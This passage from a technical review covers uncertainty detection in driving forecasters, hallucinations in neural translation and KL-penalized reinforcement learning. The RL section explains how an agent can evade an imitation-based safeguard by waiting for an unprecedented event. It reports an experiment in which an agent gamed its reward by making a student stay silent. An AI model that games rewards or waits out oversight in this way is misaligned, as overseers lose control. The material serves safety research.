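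These findings are compatible because a scene's difficulty differs from its unfamiliarity. Suppose that half the scenes in each city are easy, such as cars in a queue, and half are hard, such as cars approaching a junction. Let U be 1 in every easy scene and 5 in every hard one. The typical error is 0.5 metres in easy Moscow scenes and 2 metres in hard ones, and both errors are 30% larger in Tel Aviv. U ranks the errors well in either city, because the hard scenes have both higher U and larger errors. But U has the same distribution in both cities, so its ROC-AUC for detecting Tel Aviv is exactly 50%. If 60% of the Tel Aviv scenes were hard, the ROC-AUC would rise to 55%, although U would still contain no information about unfamiliarity.

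U probably measures difficulty because it scores paths that the models sampled. These scores, like that of the highest-scoring plan, mainly reflect the predicted spreads, which should be wide wherever drivers vary, in Moscow as much as elsewhere. The researchers likewise suggest that U failed because drivers' behaviour varies greatly in all the scenes.

A third task in *Shifts*, temperature forecasting, shows that disagreement between models can detect a shift better than total uncertainty does. The researchers trained an ensemble of ten decision-tree models on data from tropical, dry and mild climates, then tested it on snowy and polar climates later in the year. Total uncertainty, which includes the variability that each model predicts, detected the shift with a ROC-AUC of 66%. A measure of disagreement between the models reached 80%, but was slightly worse at identifying large errors.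 This suggests that disagreement might have detected the new cities better than U did, though decision trees trained on weather data may extrapolate differently from neural networks trained on traffic.

### Forecasting the past

A newer detector does considerably better on the same evaluation scenes. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) use the recent past to test the forecaster, because the true future path is not available when a car makes its forecast. They split the five seconds of observed motion into 12 early positions and 13 later ones, and train a new network to forecast the later positions from the early ones. This network uses the internal features of an existing forecasting model, which they leave unchanged.

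In a new scene, the detector makes this forecast and computes a loss, the negative log-likelihood of the true later positions under the forecast. It then computes how fast the loss would change if the inputs to the network's last layer changed slightly. The size of this gradient is the warning score, and a large value indicates an unfamiliar scene.

The score reached a ROC-AUC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The loss alone reached only 51%, so checking how well the network forecasts the past does not work. The choice of layer also mattered, as gradients taken at the features from the existing model gave 60.2% and gradients for all the weights gave 58.7%.

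A simplified calculation shows how the gradient can carry information that the loss lacks. For one coordinate with error r and predicted spread σ, the loss is ln σ + r²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to the predicted centre has size r/σ². An error of 24 centimetres with a spread of 10 centimetres has about the same loss as an error of 1 metre with a spread of 1 metre, but its gradient is about 24 times as large. The gradient is therefore large for forecasts that are confident and wrong, even when the narrow spread keeps the loss low. The detector takes its gradient further back in the network, so this is only a possible explanation for the result.

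A ROC-AUC of 71% is modest for a warning based on a single scene. If the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with equal spreads, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only about 19% of the shifted scenes. A car in an unfamiliar city could average its scores over many scenes. Under the same assumptions, averaging 25 independent scenes would raise the detection rate to about 99%. But successive scenes on one drive are not independent, and averaging would not help at a single strange junction.

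The direction of the score is also unreliable. De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data of Argoverse, another collection of recorded traffic, and treated the missing manoeuvres as unfamiliar. They report ROC-AUCs of 70% to 79%. However, the unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of the result on Yandex's data. The researchers suspect that training had not converged properly after they removed so many examples. In such cases, a car that treats large gradients as warnings would be less cautious in the situations missing from its training data.

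They also used the detector to monitor a simulated car that had learned to drive from rewards. One second before a collision, the score separated 1,000 collision episodes from 1,000 safe ones with a ROC-AUC of 96% at intersections and roundabouts and 99.9% when merging. The road types were the same as in training, so this experiment tested whether the detector could recognize an approaching crash rather than an unfamiliar place. The simpler detectors also reached at least 99% when merging.

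None of this shows that the detector would improve a likelihood-based planner. Its score depends on the scene and the vehicle's past motion but not on any proposed plan, so a safe plan and a crash plan at the same junction get the same score. A car could use the score to decide when to slow down or request help, but not to choose between turning left and right. The simulated car also did not use the warnings to change its driving.

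### The same kind of score in translation

A translation model assigns a probability to a sentence y in one language given a sentence x in another. Like the driving densities, it splits the score into steps:

log P(y|x) = Σ_j log P(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_{j−1})

Here y_j is the jth word, or piece of a word, and the last y_j is a marker that ends the sentence. Such systems usually choose a translation by beam search, which builds sentences from left to right and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial sentences.

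*Shifts* trained three English–Russian translation models mainly on news and parliamentary text, then tested them on about 3,000 news sentences and about 3,000 sentences from the discussion site Reddit, with slang, spelling mistakes and emojis. It measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. The ensemble of the three models scored 30.1 on news and 21.5 on Reddit.

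The uncertainty score was the negative log-likelihood averaged over the five sentences that beam search returned, which is almost the same as U in the driving test. This time it separated the informal text from the news with a ROC-AUC of 80.1%. A single model reached 79.2%, so the extra models contributed little to detection. On the development set, which used different texts, the figures were about 69%.

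Likelihood may have worked so much better here because slang and misspellings left the models without a clear next word, so they spread the probability over many words and even the best sentences scored low. If so, this resembles the experiments of Kang and colleagues, in which unfamiliar inputs made the predictions more spread out. Streets in Tel Aviv apparently did not have that effect on the driving models' predictions.

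The translation score was also much less useful for ranking errors. If we replace translations with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain as in the driving test, the average remaining error is 34.6, compared with 36.4 for a random order. The gain is small partly because most translations had errors of similar size, which leaves less to gain from a good ranking. Still, a score can detect a shift but hardly rank the errors, as it did here, or rank the errors without detecting the shift, as the same kind of score did in traffic.

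Better translations were often among the five candidates. The researchers scored individual sentences with GLEU, a relative of BLEU. On Reddit text, the candidates averaged 23.6 when weighted by the models' confidence, while the best of the five scored 29.9, close to the weighted average of 30.9 on news. Picking out the best candidate requires the human translation, which a working system would not have. The gap between average and best was also about 6 points on news. The informal text therefore made all the candidates worse, but did not make the models much worse at choosing among them.

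### Finding the most likely translation

Beam search can miss the sentence with the highest probability. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested what happens when the search always finds it. Adding a word can only lower a sentence's log-probability, so the search can discard a partial sentence and all its continuations once it scores below the best complete sentence found so far. This made exact search possible, though too slow for everyday use. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with a model that translated into German.

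| Search | BLEU | Missed the most likely output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, ten candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the model assigned the highest probability to an empty translation. Beam search gave good results only because it failed to find the most probable outputs. The sentences were ordinary news text, so the problem did not depend on an unfamiliar context.

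A model can give an empty translation a higher probability than a good one. Suppose a good translation has twenty words and the model gives each correct word a probability of 0.7. The whole sentence then has a probability of about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the sentence immediately, the empty translation scores higher. The empty translation resembles the small group of plans in the earlier driving example that had little total probability but a high peak, and training does just as little to remove it.

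Larger models reduced the problem without removing it. The best system that Stahlberg and Byrne tested gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) confirmed that, even with very wide beams, beam search in conventional models missed the most likely sentence about 20% of the time. It also tested a different training objective, SCONES, which with a suitable setting reduced search failures and brought the most likely translation closer to an adequate one. But the setting that reduced search failures most did not always give the best translations.

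### Fluent translations of something else

A wrong translation can also be long and grammatical. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system only on medical text and tested it on software documentation, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Its BLEU score fell from 61.5 on medical text to an average of 11.7 on the other four. A system trained on all five kinds of text averaged 35.4 on the same four, so the difficulty of those texts explains only part of the fall.

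In a manual check, 35% of translations of non-medical text were at least partly fluent but did not match the source, compared with 2% for medical text. For example, the system translated a German subtitle meaning "But be subtle about it" as a statement about how a drug behaves in patients with kidney problems. An older statistical system, which has to account for the words of the source, made this kind of error in only 4% of cases, although its BLEU score was about the same.

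Müller and colleagues explain that a neural translator is essentially a model of the target language that takes the source sentence as an extra input. When the source is unlike the training data, the model may ignore it and produce a typical sentence from its training domain. This is the same drift towards a typical answer, but the answer is now specific and can easily mislead a reader. Training the system to reconstruct the source sentence from its own translation reduced these fabrications from 35% to 29%.

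Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct translation of each non-medical German sentence with those it gave to a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation had clearly higher probabilities only for the first few words. After that, the probabilities were similar. If a search starts on a medical sentence by mistake, the later probabilities therefore do little to correct it.

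Widening the beam made the fabrications more common. In one version of the system, they accounted for 27% of translations with a beam of one, 33% with four and 39% with fifty, while BLEU rose from 10.6 to 11.2 and then fell to 9.4. A narrow beam drops many fabricated medical sentences early because their first words score poorly, but a wide beam keeps them long enough for higher-scoring later words to make up the difference. When the input is medical text, the correct first words outscore the alternatives by much more, so the system seldom outputs a fabricated sentence.

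Wang and Sennrich connect the problem to training, where the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, although in use it has to continue from its own. They therefore trained the model further on complete translations it had generated, which reduced the fabrications from 33% to 26% with a beam of four. The recurrent driving network in *Shifts* also improved when it learned from its own sampled positions. Like DAgger, both changes expose the learner to the results of its own choices, but they don't need an expert to provide new answers.

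A follow-up, *Progressive Translation* (2023), also found that fabrications are more common outside the training domain. Its method, which translates through intermediate sequences, improved BLEU on unfamiliar text. But the version with the higher BLEU score produced about as many fabrications as a simpler version, or more. An average quality score can therefore improve while the most misleading errors remain. All these results come from systems with fairly narrow training data, so the percentages are not estimates for current translation software.

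### Where driving differs from translation

The driving planners described so far cannot produce anything exactly like the empty translation, because their plans always have the same number of steps. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the output to the length of the beam-search translation, exact search scored 37.0 BLEU on a subset of the sentences, the same as beam search. With the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9. Much of the damage therefore came from comparing sentences of different lengths, and thorough search is not harmful in itself.

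Giving every plan the same length does not remove every such bias. The positions of waiting cars vary little, so a density can have a very high peak on a plan to stay still. It is not known whether this contributes to cars getting stuck. The experiment with random medical sentences applies more directly to driving, because those sentences were as long as the correct ones and still received similar scores after the first few words.

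Translation probabilities also have an absolute scale that driving densities lack. A sentence's probability cannot exceed one, whereas a driving model can keep raising its highest density by narrowing its predicted distributions. This may be another reason a likelihood threshold works better for text, although nobody has tested that explanation.

A driving planner has a goal likelihood, which rules out many plans that lead away from the destination. But a moving car always has to act, and its errors can compound. A translator can withhold a doubtful sentence, and a bad translation does not change the next sentence to be translated.

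## Reward-seeking agents held close to a learned imitator

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to increase that reward. The policy is the probability distribution from which it picks an action in each context. A reward seldom captures everything the designers want, so an agent that pursues it hard may find harmful behaviour that earns a high reward. A common safeguard keeps the agent close to an imitator trained on demonstrations by using the expert density as a penalty in the agent's objective. Errors in that density in unfamiliar contexts can then mislead the agent much as they mislead a planner.

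### The penalty

Let π(y|x) be the agent's policy and q(y|x) the imitator, where y is now usually a single action instead of a four-second plan. At each step the agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence

KL(π ‖ q) = ∫ π(y|x) [log π(y|x) − log q(y|x)] dy

The coefficient λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. This KL divergence is averaged over the agent's own actions, whereas the one minimised in imitation training is averaged over the expert's. The objective therefore depends most on q at the actions the agent favours, whether or not an expert ever took them. If the agent gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under q, the penalty is infinite, by a convention that *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) states explicitly.

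If log q is 10 nats too low at some action, the agent pays 10λ too much each time it takes that action. If log q is 10 nats too high, it pays 10λ too little. For a single decision with reward r(x, y), the best policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ q(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)

The logarithm of the right-hand side is log q(y|x) + r(x, y)/λ. This is the planning objective from the start of the report, with r/λ in place of the goal term. The agent samples from the resulting distribution, whereas the planner picks the y that maximizes it.

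Suppose that a dangerous action earns 1 more unit of reward than the safe one and that λ is 0.1. The exponential multiplies the odds of the dangerous action by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the expert would take it once in a billion decisions and q assigns it that same probability, the agent takes it about twice in 100,000. If q wrongly assigns it a probability of one in a thousand, the agent takes it 96% of the time. Imitation training, as before, does little to correct such an error. The reverse error matters just as much, because if q assigns a probability of one in a billion to an action that is both safe and more rewarding, the agent will almost never take it.

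### An imitator that is too sure of itself

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that a popular kind of imitator makes the penalty far too large. This imitator is a neural network trained by maximum likelihood to output a Gaussian over actions. In one task, a simulated hand has to open a door, and the context is a list of 39 numbers. The network's predicted variance was fairly small along the demonstrations and almost zero away from them, where it kept falling as training continued.

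Kang and colleagues saw the opposite in their image experiments, perhaps because, as Rocha and colleagues suggest, networks with many inputs extrapolate differently from those with few.

For one coordinate of the action, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the divergence between two Gaussians is

KL(π ‖ q) = ln(σ_q/σ_π) + [σ_π² + (μ_π − μ_q)²]/(2σ_q²) − ½

If the agent's standard deviation is 0.1 and its mean is 0.3 away from the imitator's, the penalty is 4.5 nats when the imitator's standard deviation is also 0.1, and 497 nats when it is 0.01. The gradients the agent learns from grow as well. The slope of log q at an action y has size |y − μ_q|/σ_q², which at the agent's mean rises from 30 to 3,000. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient of the agent's objective grows without limit as σ_q approaches zero. The penalty then outweighs the reward and pulls the agent towards the imitator's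 mean, even in contexts where that mean is a poor guess.

To check that the variance was the cause, they fixed the imitator's means at values that achieved 60% of the best possible performance on simulated walking tasks, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. Smaller variances made the penalty and the gradients larger, and the agent's returns collapsed or grew more slowly. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

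Rudner and colleagues set a minimum variance of about 0.01 for the networks and ensembles in their main experiments, but training still went badly. A minimum limits the size of the penalty but does not make the variance rise where the imitator lacks data. They also tried extra regularisation while fitting the network, which did not stop the collapse, and distributions with heavier tails, which only made the problem milder. Ensembles did not fully prevent the collapse either.

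### Computing the variance from the demonstrations themselves

Their own repair replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a non-parametric model that keeps the demonstrations and compares each new context with them, instead of compressing them into a fixed set of weights. Suppose the model's prior for the action has mean 0 and variance 1, and there is one demonstration, with action a. Let k measure the similarity between the new context and the demonstrated one, from 1 for identical contexts down to 0. The model predicts the action k·a with variance 1 − k². A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the contexts in units of a chosen length. The variance is then 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. The variance has to rise away from the data, as in the repair that Detlefsen and colleagues proposed for variance networks.

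Rudner and colleagues tested the method on three walking and running tasks, with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. They also tested it on two tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, turning a pen to a target position and unlatching and opening a door, with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. In the hand tasks, the agent received a reward only for finishing. On the door task, the agent with the Gaussian process reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 steps of practice. AWAC, the previous leading method, needed four times as many steps, and most of the other methods learned nothing useful.

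A further experiment on the door varied only the source of the imitator's variance. All the imitators used the Gaussian process's means, which alone open the door about 80% of the time. Agents trained with the Gaussian process's variance reached nearly 100%, while those trained with variances from a network, an ensemble or dropout reached at most 20% and later got worse. A badly calibrated penalty can therefore leave an agent much worse than the imitator it started from.

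On a running task, the Gaussian process did as well with one demonstration as with fifteen. An ensemble and a dropout network were competitive with it when given fifteen, so the choice of model mattered less when the demonstrations covered more contexts. Computing the variance takes longer as the data grow. It raised the time for one round of training on that task from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 data points, and from 12 to 47 with 15,000. The method also needs a sensible measure of distance between contexts, which is easier to define for joint angles than for a camera image or a laser scan. Rudner and colleagues leave image inputs to later research.

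Wide variances also weaken the safeguard. In the earlier example, if the imitator's standard deviation rises to 1, moving the agent's mean from 0.3 to 1.0 away from the imitator's raises the penalty only from 1.9 to 2.3 nats. Rudner and colleagues want this because it encourages the agent to explore where the demonstrations offer no guidance, and failing to open a simulated door does no damage. On an unfamiliar road, however, such a weak penalty would let a real car do almost anything the reward favoured.

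### An imitator that rules out too little

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that any imitator that accounts well for its own uncertainty has to be this permissive in new situations, and that a capable agent can exploit that. They were writing about language models, which companies commonly train first to predict human text and then to earn rewards, with a KL penalty for straying from the original predictor.

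They start from the point that closeness to an imitator does not guarantee closeness to the expert. Suppose the expert never drives through a barrier, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1%. The divergence from expert to imitator, which imitation training minimises, is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the expert, because the agent sometimes does what the expert never does.

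A Bayesian imitator keeps many models of the expert and weights each by its posterior probability given the demonstrations. It predicts with the weighted average

ξ(y|x) = Σ_k w_k q_k(y|x)

This is the averaging of likelihoods that put a crash plan first in the three-plan example. If a single model k with weight w_k would behave in some way π from now on, then ξ gives every sequence of actions at least w_k times its probability under π. So

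KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ ln(1/w_k)

The bound applies to the entire future, however long. An agent can adopt the behaviour of a model with a weight of one in a million, and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be at most 13.8 nats.

Evidence removes a bad model only if the model has made bad predictions. For example, a careful driver might be recorded only on roads without snow. One model predicts that she drives carefully everywhere, and another that she drives carefully until the first snow and then takes the fastest route regardless of danger. If describing the extra rule takes 20 bits, a prior that halves a model's weight for every bit gives the second model about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the first model's weight. Both models make identical predictions about every recorded drive, so no number of further drives without snow would change this ratio.

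When it snows, an agent that switches to reckless driving incurs a penalty of about 13.9 nats at the first action on which the models differ. That action contradicts the careful model. The imitator conditions on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions, so it then predicts reckless driving too, and the agent incurs no further penalty. Over an hour with ten decisions a second, the penalty averages 0.0004 nats per decision.

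### The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction, which considers every model a computer program could express and gives an n-bit program a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The agent maximises a utility U, a computable function of everything that happens up to a final time, with values between 0 and 1. It predicts the results of its actions with the same kind of weighted mixture of models. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x, and h is the history so far.

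Theorem 1 concerns any event E that happens for the first time at step t. For every value v below the best expected utility available, some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ Δ ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d

The divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions and takes the worst case over what the agent might observe. The constant d is the length of some standard program code and does not depend on U, E, the date or the amount of training. The third term is the length of a number that the program uses to determine when its search has found a good enough policy. Since v is free, one can choose it to make this number simple. The printed theorem divides Δ by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound, but the proof supports the version here.

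The proof generalises the snow example. For every model of the demonstrator, there is another program that behaves identically until E and then runs the near-optimal policy. This program is at most Δ bits longer, so it has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original model's weight, and observations before E do not change that ratio. Together, the altered models have at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior, and the bound on the divergence follows as before.

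If Δ is 60 bits, the agent can obtain near-maximal utility with a total divergence of 42 nats from the imitator, even if the people being imitated would never act that way. Cohen and colleagues base the claim that near-maximal utility is harmful on earlier work on imperfect rewards, since the theorem does not show it. That work includes their own argument that an advanced agent could secure the highest reward by seizing control of the process that delivers it.

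The theorem also doesn't give actual values of Δ. A strict enough limit on total divergence would still rule out the near-optimal policy, and if Δ were 1,000 bits, that limit could be several hundred nats. But more data would raise the safe limit extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the arrival of the billionth time step is unprecedented when it happens, yet takes only a few words to describe. An agent that can wait could imitate people until such an event, using almost none of the divergence it is allowed, and then switch to seeking reward.

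Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence does not help. Total variation distance measures how much probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. If the limit is a tenth, the agent can move a tenth of its probability onto a plan that no expert would follow. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit the agent raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of the expert. A KL limit with a perfect copy would at least prevent the agent from doing anything that the expert has zero probability of doing.

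### A teacher who stops talking

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text, in three roles. It played the student in a written conversation with a teacher, served as the imitator in the penalty, and supplied its internal activations as input to a small trainable layer that controlled the teacher. After each student reply, another model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

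A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore gave the agent a total divergence budget for each episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

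The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it in the first few turns to establish a pattern of mutual silence, after which staying silent used little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing to make room for more turns. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change of spacing, and the teacher only partly managed to silence the student.

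GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not the judge in training, then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the original model's teaching better than that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of pairs, and better than that of the 10-nat agents in 85%. It also rated the original model more complex and unpredictable in 96% and 71% of pairs, respectively.

If an agent almost always adopts a behaviour while its KL divergence from the imitator is at most 10 nats, the imitator must give that behaviour a probability of at least about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues did not count real conversations, but they doubt that even one in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from real teachers than from the imitator.

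They also doubled the episodes to 512 tokens while keeping the same limit on total divergence, which halved the average allowed per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The total divergence therefore matters more than the average per token, as the snow example suggests.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can push a predictive model into a simple pattern while diverging little from the model's predictions. Silence is simple, but not because it earns the most reward, so the experiment does not test the claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. It also did not compare familiar with unfamiliar conversations, so it does not show that novelty reduces the divergence.

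### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues take their remedy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). That paper's imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight. It treats a model as plausible if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

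Suppose one plausible model gives left, right and stop probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The minimum probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0.8, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If one model gives left a probability of 1 and the other gives right a probability of 1, all the minimums are zero and the imitator always asks. The worst-case rule of Filos and colleagues also takes a minimum over models, but it has to carry out the best available plan even when every plan is bad.

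If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the minimum never exceeds the demonstrator's probability for any action. An agent's divergence from this pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. In the snow example, the careful model gives reckless driving a probability of zero, so the minimum is zero and the penalty is infinite. Sometimes every action has an infinite penalty, so the agent must be allowed to decline to act.

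The original paper concerns the imitator alone, without a reward. Its main guarantee is that an event which would have been unlikely with the demonstrator always in control also has a bounded probability with the imitator in control. No environment has to restart after a mistake, unlike in the earlier theory of imitation. Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator and |A| the number of possible actions. The true demonstrator stays among the plausible models for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, an event with probability p under the demonstrator has, for very small p, a probability of at most roughly

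t² s/(ln(1/p))³, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

within the first t steps. The requests for help also become rarer. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, then the expected value of Σ_t θ_t³ is at most s. This permits endless requests at a falling rate. For example, if θ_t fell as 1/√t, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps, and by the end only once in a thousand.

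Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a travel agent who sends restaurant preferences for three clients to a colleague. Each preference has four yes-or-no features, and the imitator has 531,441 models of how the travel agent chooses them. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run. About 12,300 steps in a run call for a recommendation, so it asked in roughly 4% of them. No client left because of unsuitable recommendations.

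The theoretical limits are far weaker than this performance. With the example's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the limit on the probability of a bad event falls below 1 only if ln(1/p) exceeds about 6 × 10¹⁹. In practice, the guarantee therefore covers things the demonstrator would never do, for which the minimum is exactly zero, and offers little for things she would do very rarely. The example also has only three clients whose tastes never change, so it does not show how often the imitator would ask if new situations kept arising.

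### The price of asking

The method needs a demonstrator who remains available indefinitely and can answer requests in time. It also needs α to be well below w, the prior weight of the true demonstrator, but nobody knows w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general way to estimate it. A smaller α is safer, but the limit on the number of requests grows as 1/α³.

Computation is an even greater obstacle. Cohen and colleagues could not test a language model with a pessimistic imitator because nobody knows how to approximate one efficiently. They suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards such an approximation, but they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities. A handful of networks can fall far short of that coverage, as the driving ensembles that got stuck in busy towns did.

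Finally, the guarantees assume that one of the models is exactly right about the demonstrator. Otherwise every plausible model could assign too high a probability to the same dangerous action, and the minimum would be too high as well. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this assumption is unrealistic in many settings. They think a close approximation might be enough but leave the question open.

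The number of requests drew the most detailed criticism when Cohen presented the work on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a case with N models, of which one is correct, and N dangerous decisions. At one of these decisions, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong model recommends against the correct action while the rest recommend it. At every decision, one model therefore differs from all the others, and the imitator can't tell whether that model is right. It has to ask N times, so the number of requests grows in proportion to 1/w.

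Cohen agreed, and said the limit he had proved was even worse. But he thought the case far-fetched, because most wrong models would make mistakes early and drop out in large groups. He also expected models that mislead the imitator at a chosen moment to choose the same few valuable moments, so one request would expose many of them. Christiano replied that a moment many models choose is a bad one, since the imitator is likely to ask for help then. If a harmful model were even 100 bits simpler than the correct one, the ratio of their weights would be about 10³⁰, and he argued that a number of requests proportional to that ratio would be unworkable.

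Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a scheme that needs fewer requests. Suppose there are two possible actions, every model is deterministic, the harmful models have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the correct model has a weight of at least δ. The imitator acts without asking only if the models for one action outweigh those for the other by more than ε, or if no remaining model supports the other. Early requests each eliminate about half the remaining weight, and later ones eliminate at least one model each. The total is about log(1/ε) + ε/δ, or roughly 110 requests when ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.00001. Christiano accepted the analysis for deterministic people but doubted that ε/δ would be small in practice.

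One reader in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* raised a different objection, that the plan works until people want an AI system to do something they could not do themselves. A person can recognise a cure for malaria and reward it without being able to demonstrate the steps. Another reader replied that if past rewards are a reasonable guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. Cohen and colleagues partly concede the objection, since they expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level but not the best possible.

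### Pessimism about the reward

Other researchers make the agent pessimistic about its reward instead of changing the imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies this approach to language models trained on human preferences. A KL penalty greatly improved the model trained with an ordinary learned reward but worsened the one trained with a pessimistic reward model, which performed well without the penalty even though it had moved far from the original model. The method avoids the need for an accurate imitator, but the experiment does not test the unprecedented events of Theorem 1.

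*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses such events. The true rewards in its setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that a reward could be as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent expects to gain little from an untried scheme and could lose a lot. If it gives a scheme a 0.1% chance of yielding −1,000 and otherwise expects 1, its expected reward is slightly below zero, so it prefers a familiar course that earns 0.9. Whenever the predicted value drops below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes control.

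Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent calls on its mentors less and less often and that its average shortfall against the best of them tends to zero. They also prove that its optimising policy never triggers a sufficiently simple type of event before a mentor has done so. Theorem 1 leaves open the possibility that an agent waits for a simple unprecedented event and then changes its behaviour. The second result rules this out only if the harmful behaviour itself has a simple description and no mentor has triggered it first.

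## Robots that monitor their own plans and surroundings

In simulated driving, the score that a deep imitative model gave its own plan did not help predict crashes. But some robot hands stop work or try to recover when their planner gives its own plans a low likelihood, and experiments suggest that this helps. This likelihood looks similar to the driving model's score but measures something different.

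### Stopping when plans look unlikely

A robot hand turning a precision screwdriver with three fingers can drop the tool after a small slip. Kumar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation*, trained a diffusion model on trajectories from normal turning. During the task, their system samples several trajectories starting from the current state of the fingers and the tool. It adds noise to each trajectory and measures how well the model removes the noise, which gives an approximate likelihood. If the average likelihood is below a threshold, the hand stops turning and begins a recovery, such as lifting the index finger and placing it back on the handle.

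In simulation, with random pushes on the screwdriver, the hand turned it by an average of 1.51 radians per trial with recovery and 1.15 without. When the hand turned a valve, recovery reduced the average remaining distance to the goal from 0.67 to 0.20 radians. Kumar and colleagues also report that 79% of the simulated screwdriver recoveries succeeded, but they count a recovery as successful if the likelihood rises above the threshold again, so the turning angles are better evidence. Recovery also risked dropping the screwdriver, which happened in 17% of recoveries in simulation and 37% on a real robot. All these figures describe the whole system and do not measure how often the alarm itself was wrong.

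The researchers also tried using the same alarm to trigger recoveries planned by maximising likelihood. The hand dropped the screwdriver in 96% of simulated recoveries and all of those on the real robot. They conclude that likelihood is useful for deciding when to recover but less useful as a planning objective. They think it varies too irregularly between neighbouring actions for their sampling-based search to find good ones. This is a different problem from overrated plans, where the search succeeds but the high score is wrong. The experiment does not show which problem caused the drops.

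Kumar, Iba and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, adapted the alarm for a planner that predicts the results of its actions. The planner samples a batch of plans, weights the predicted rewards in each by a likelihood, and carries out the first action of the best plan before planning again. The log-likelihood of one step is

ℓ_t = log p(u_t | o_t, o_{t+1}, b_t, b_{t+1})

Here o_t and o_{t+1} are the observations before and after the step, u_t is the action between them, and b_t and b_{t+1} are the system's estimates of hidden properties such as friction. If a plan has the screwdriver turning while the fingers barely move, the action does not explain the movement and the step should score low. The system adds up ℓ_t over each plan and stops the task if the average of these totals is below a threshold. To set this threshold, the researchers run trials with stopping turned off and then look for the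 value that would have worked best.

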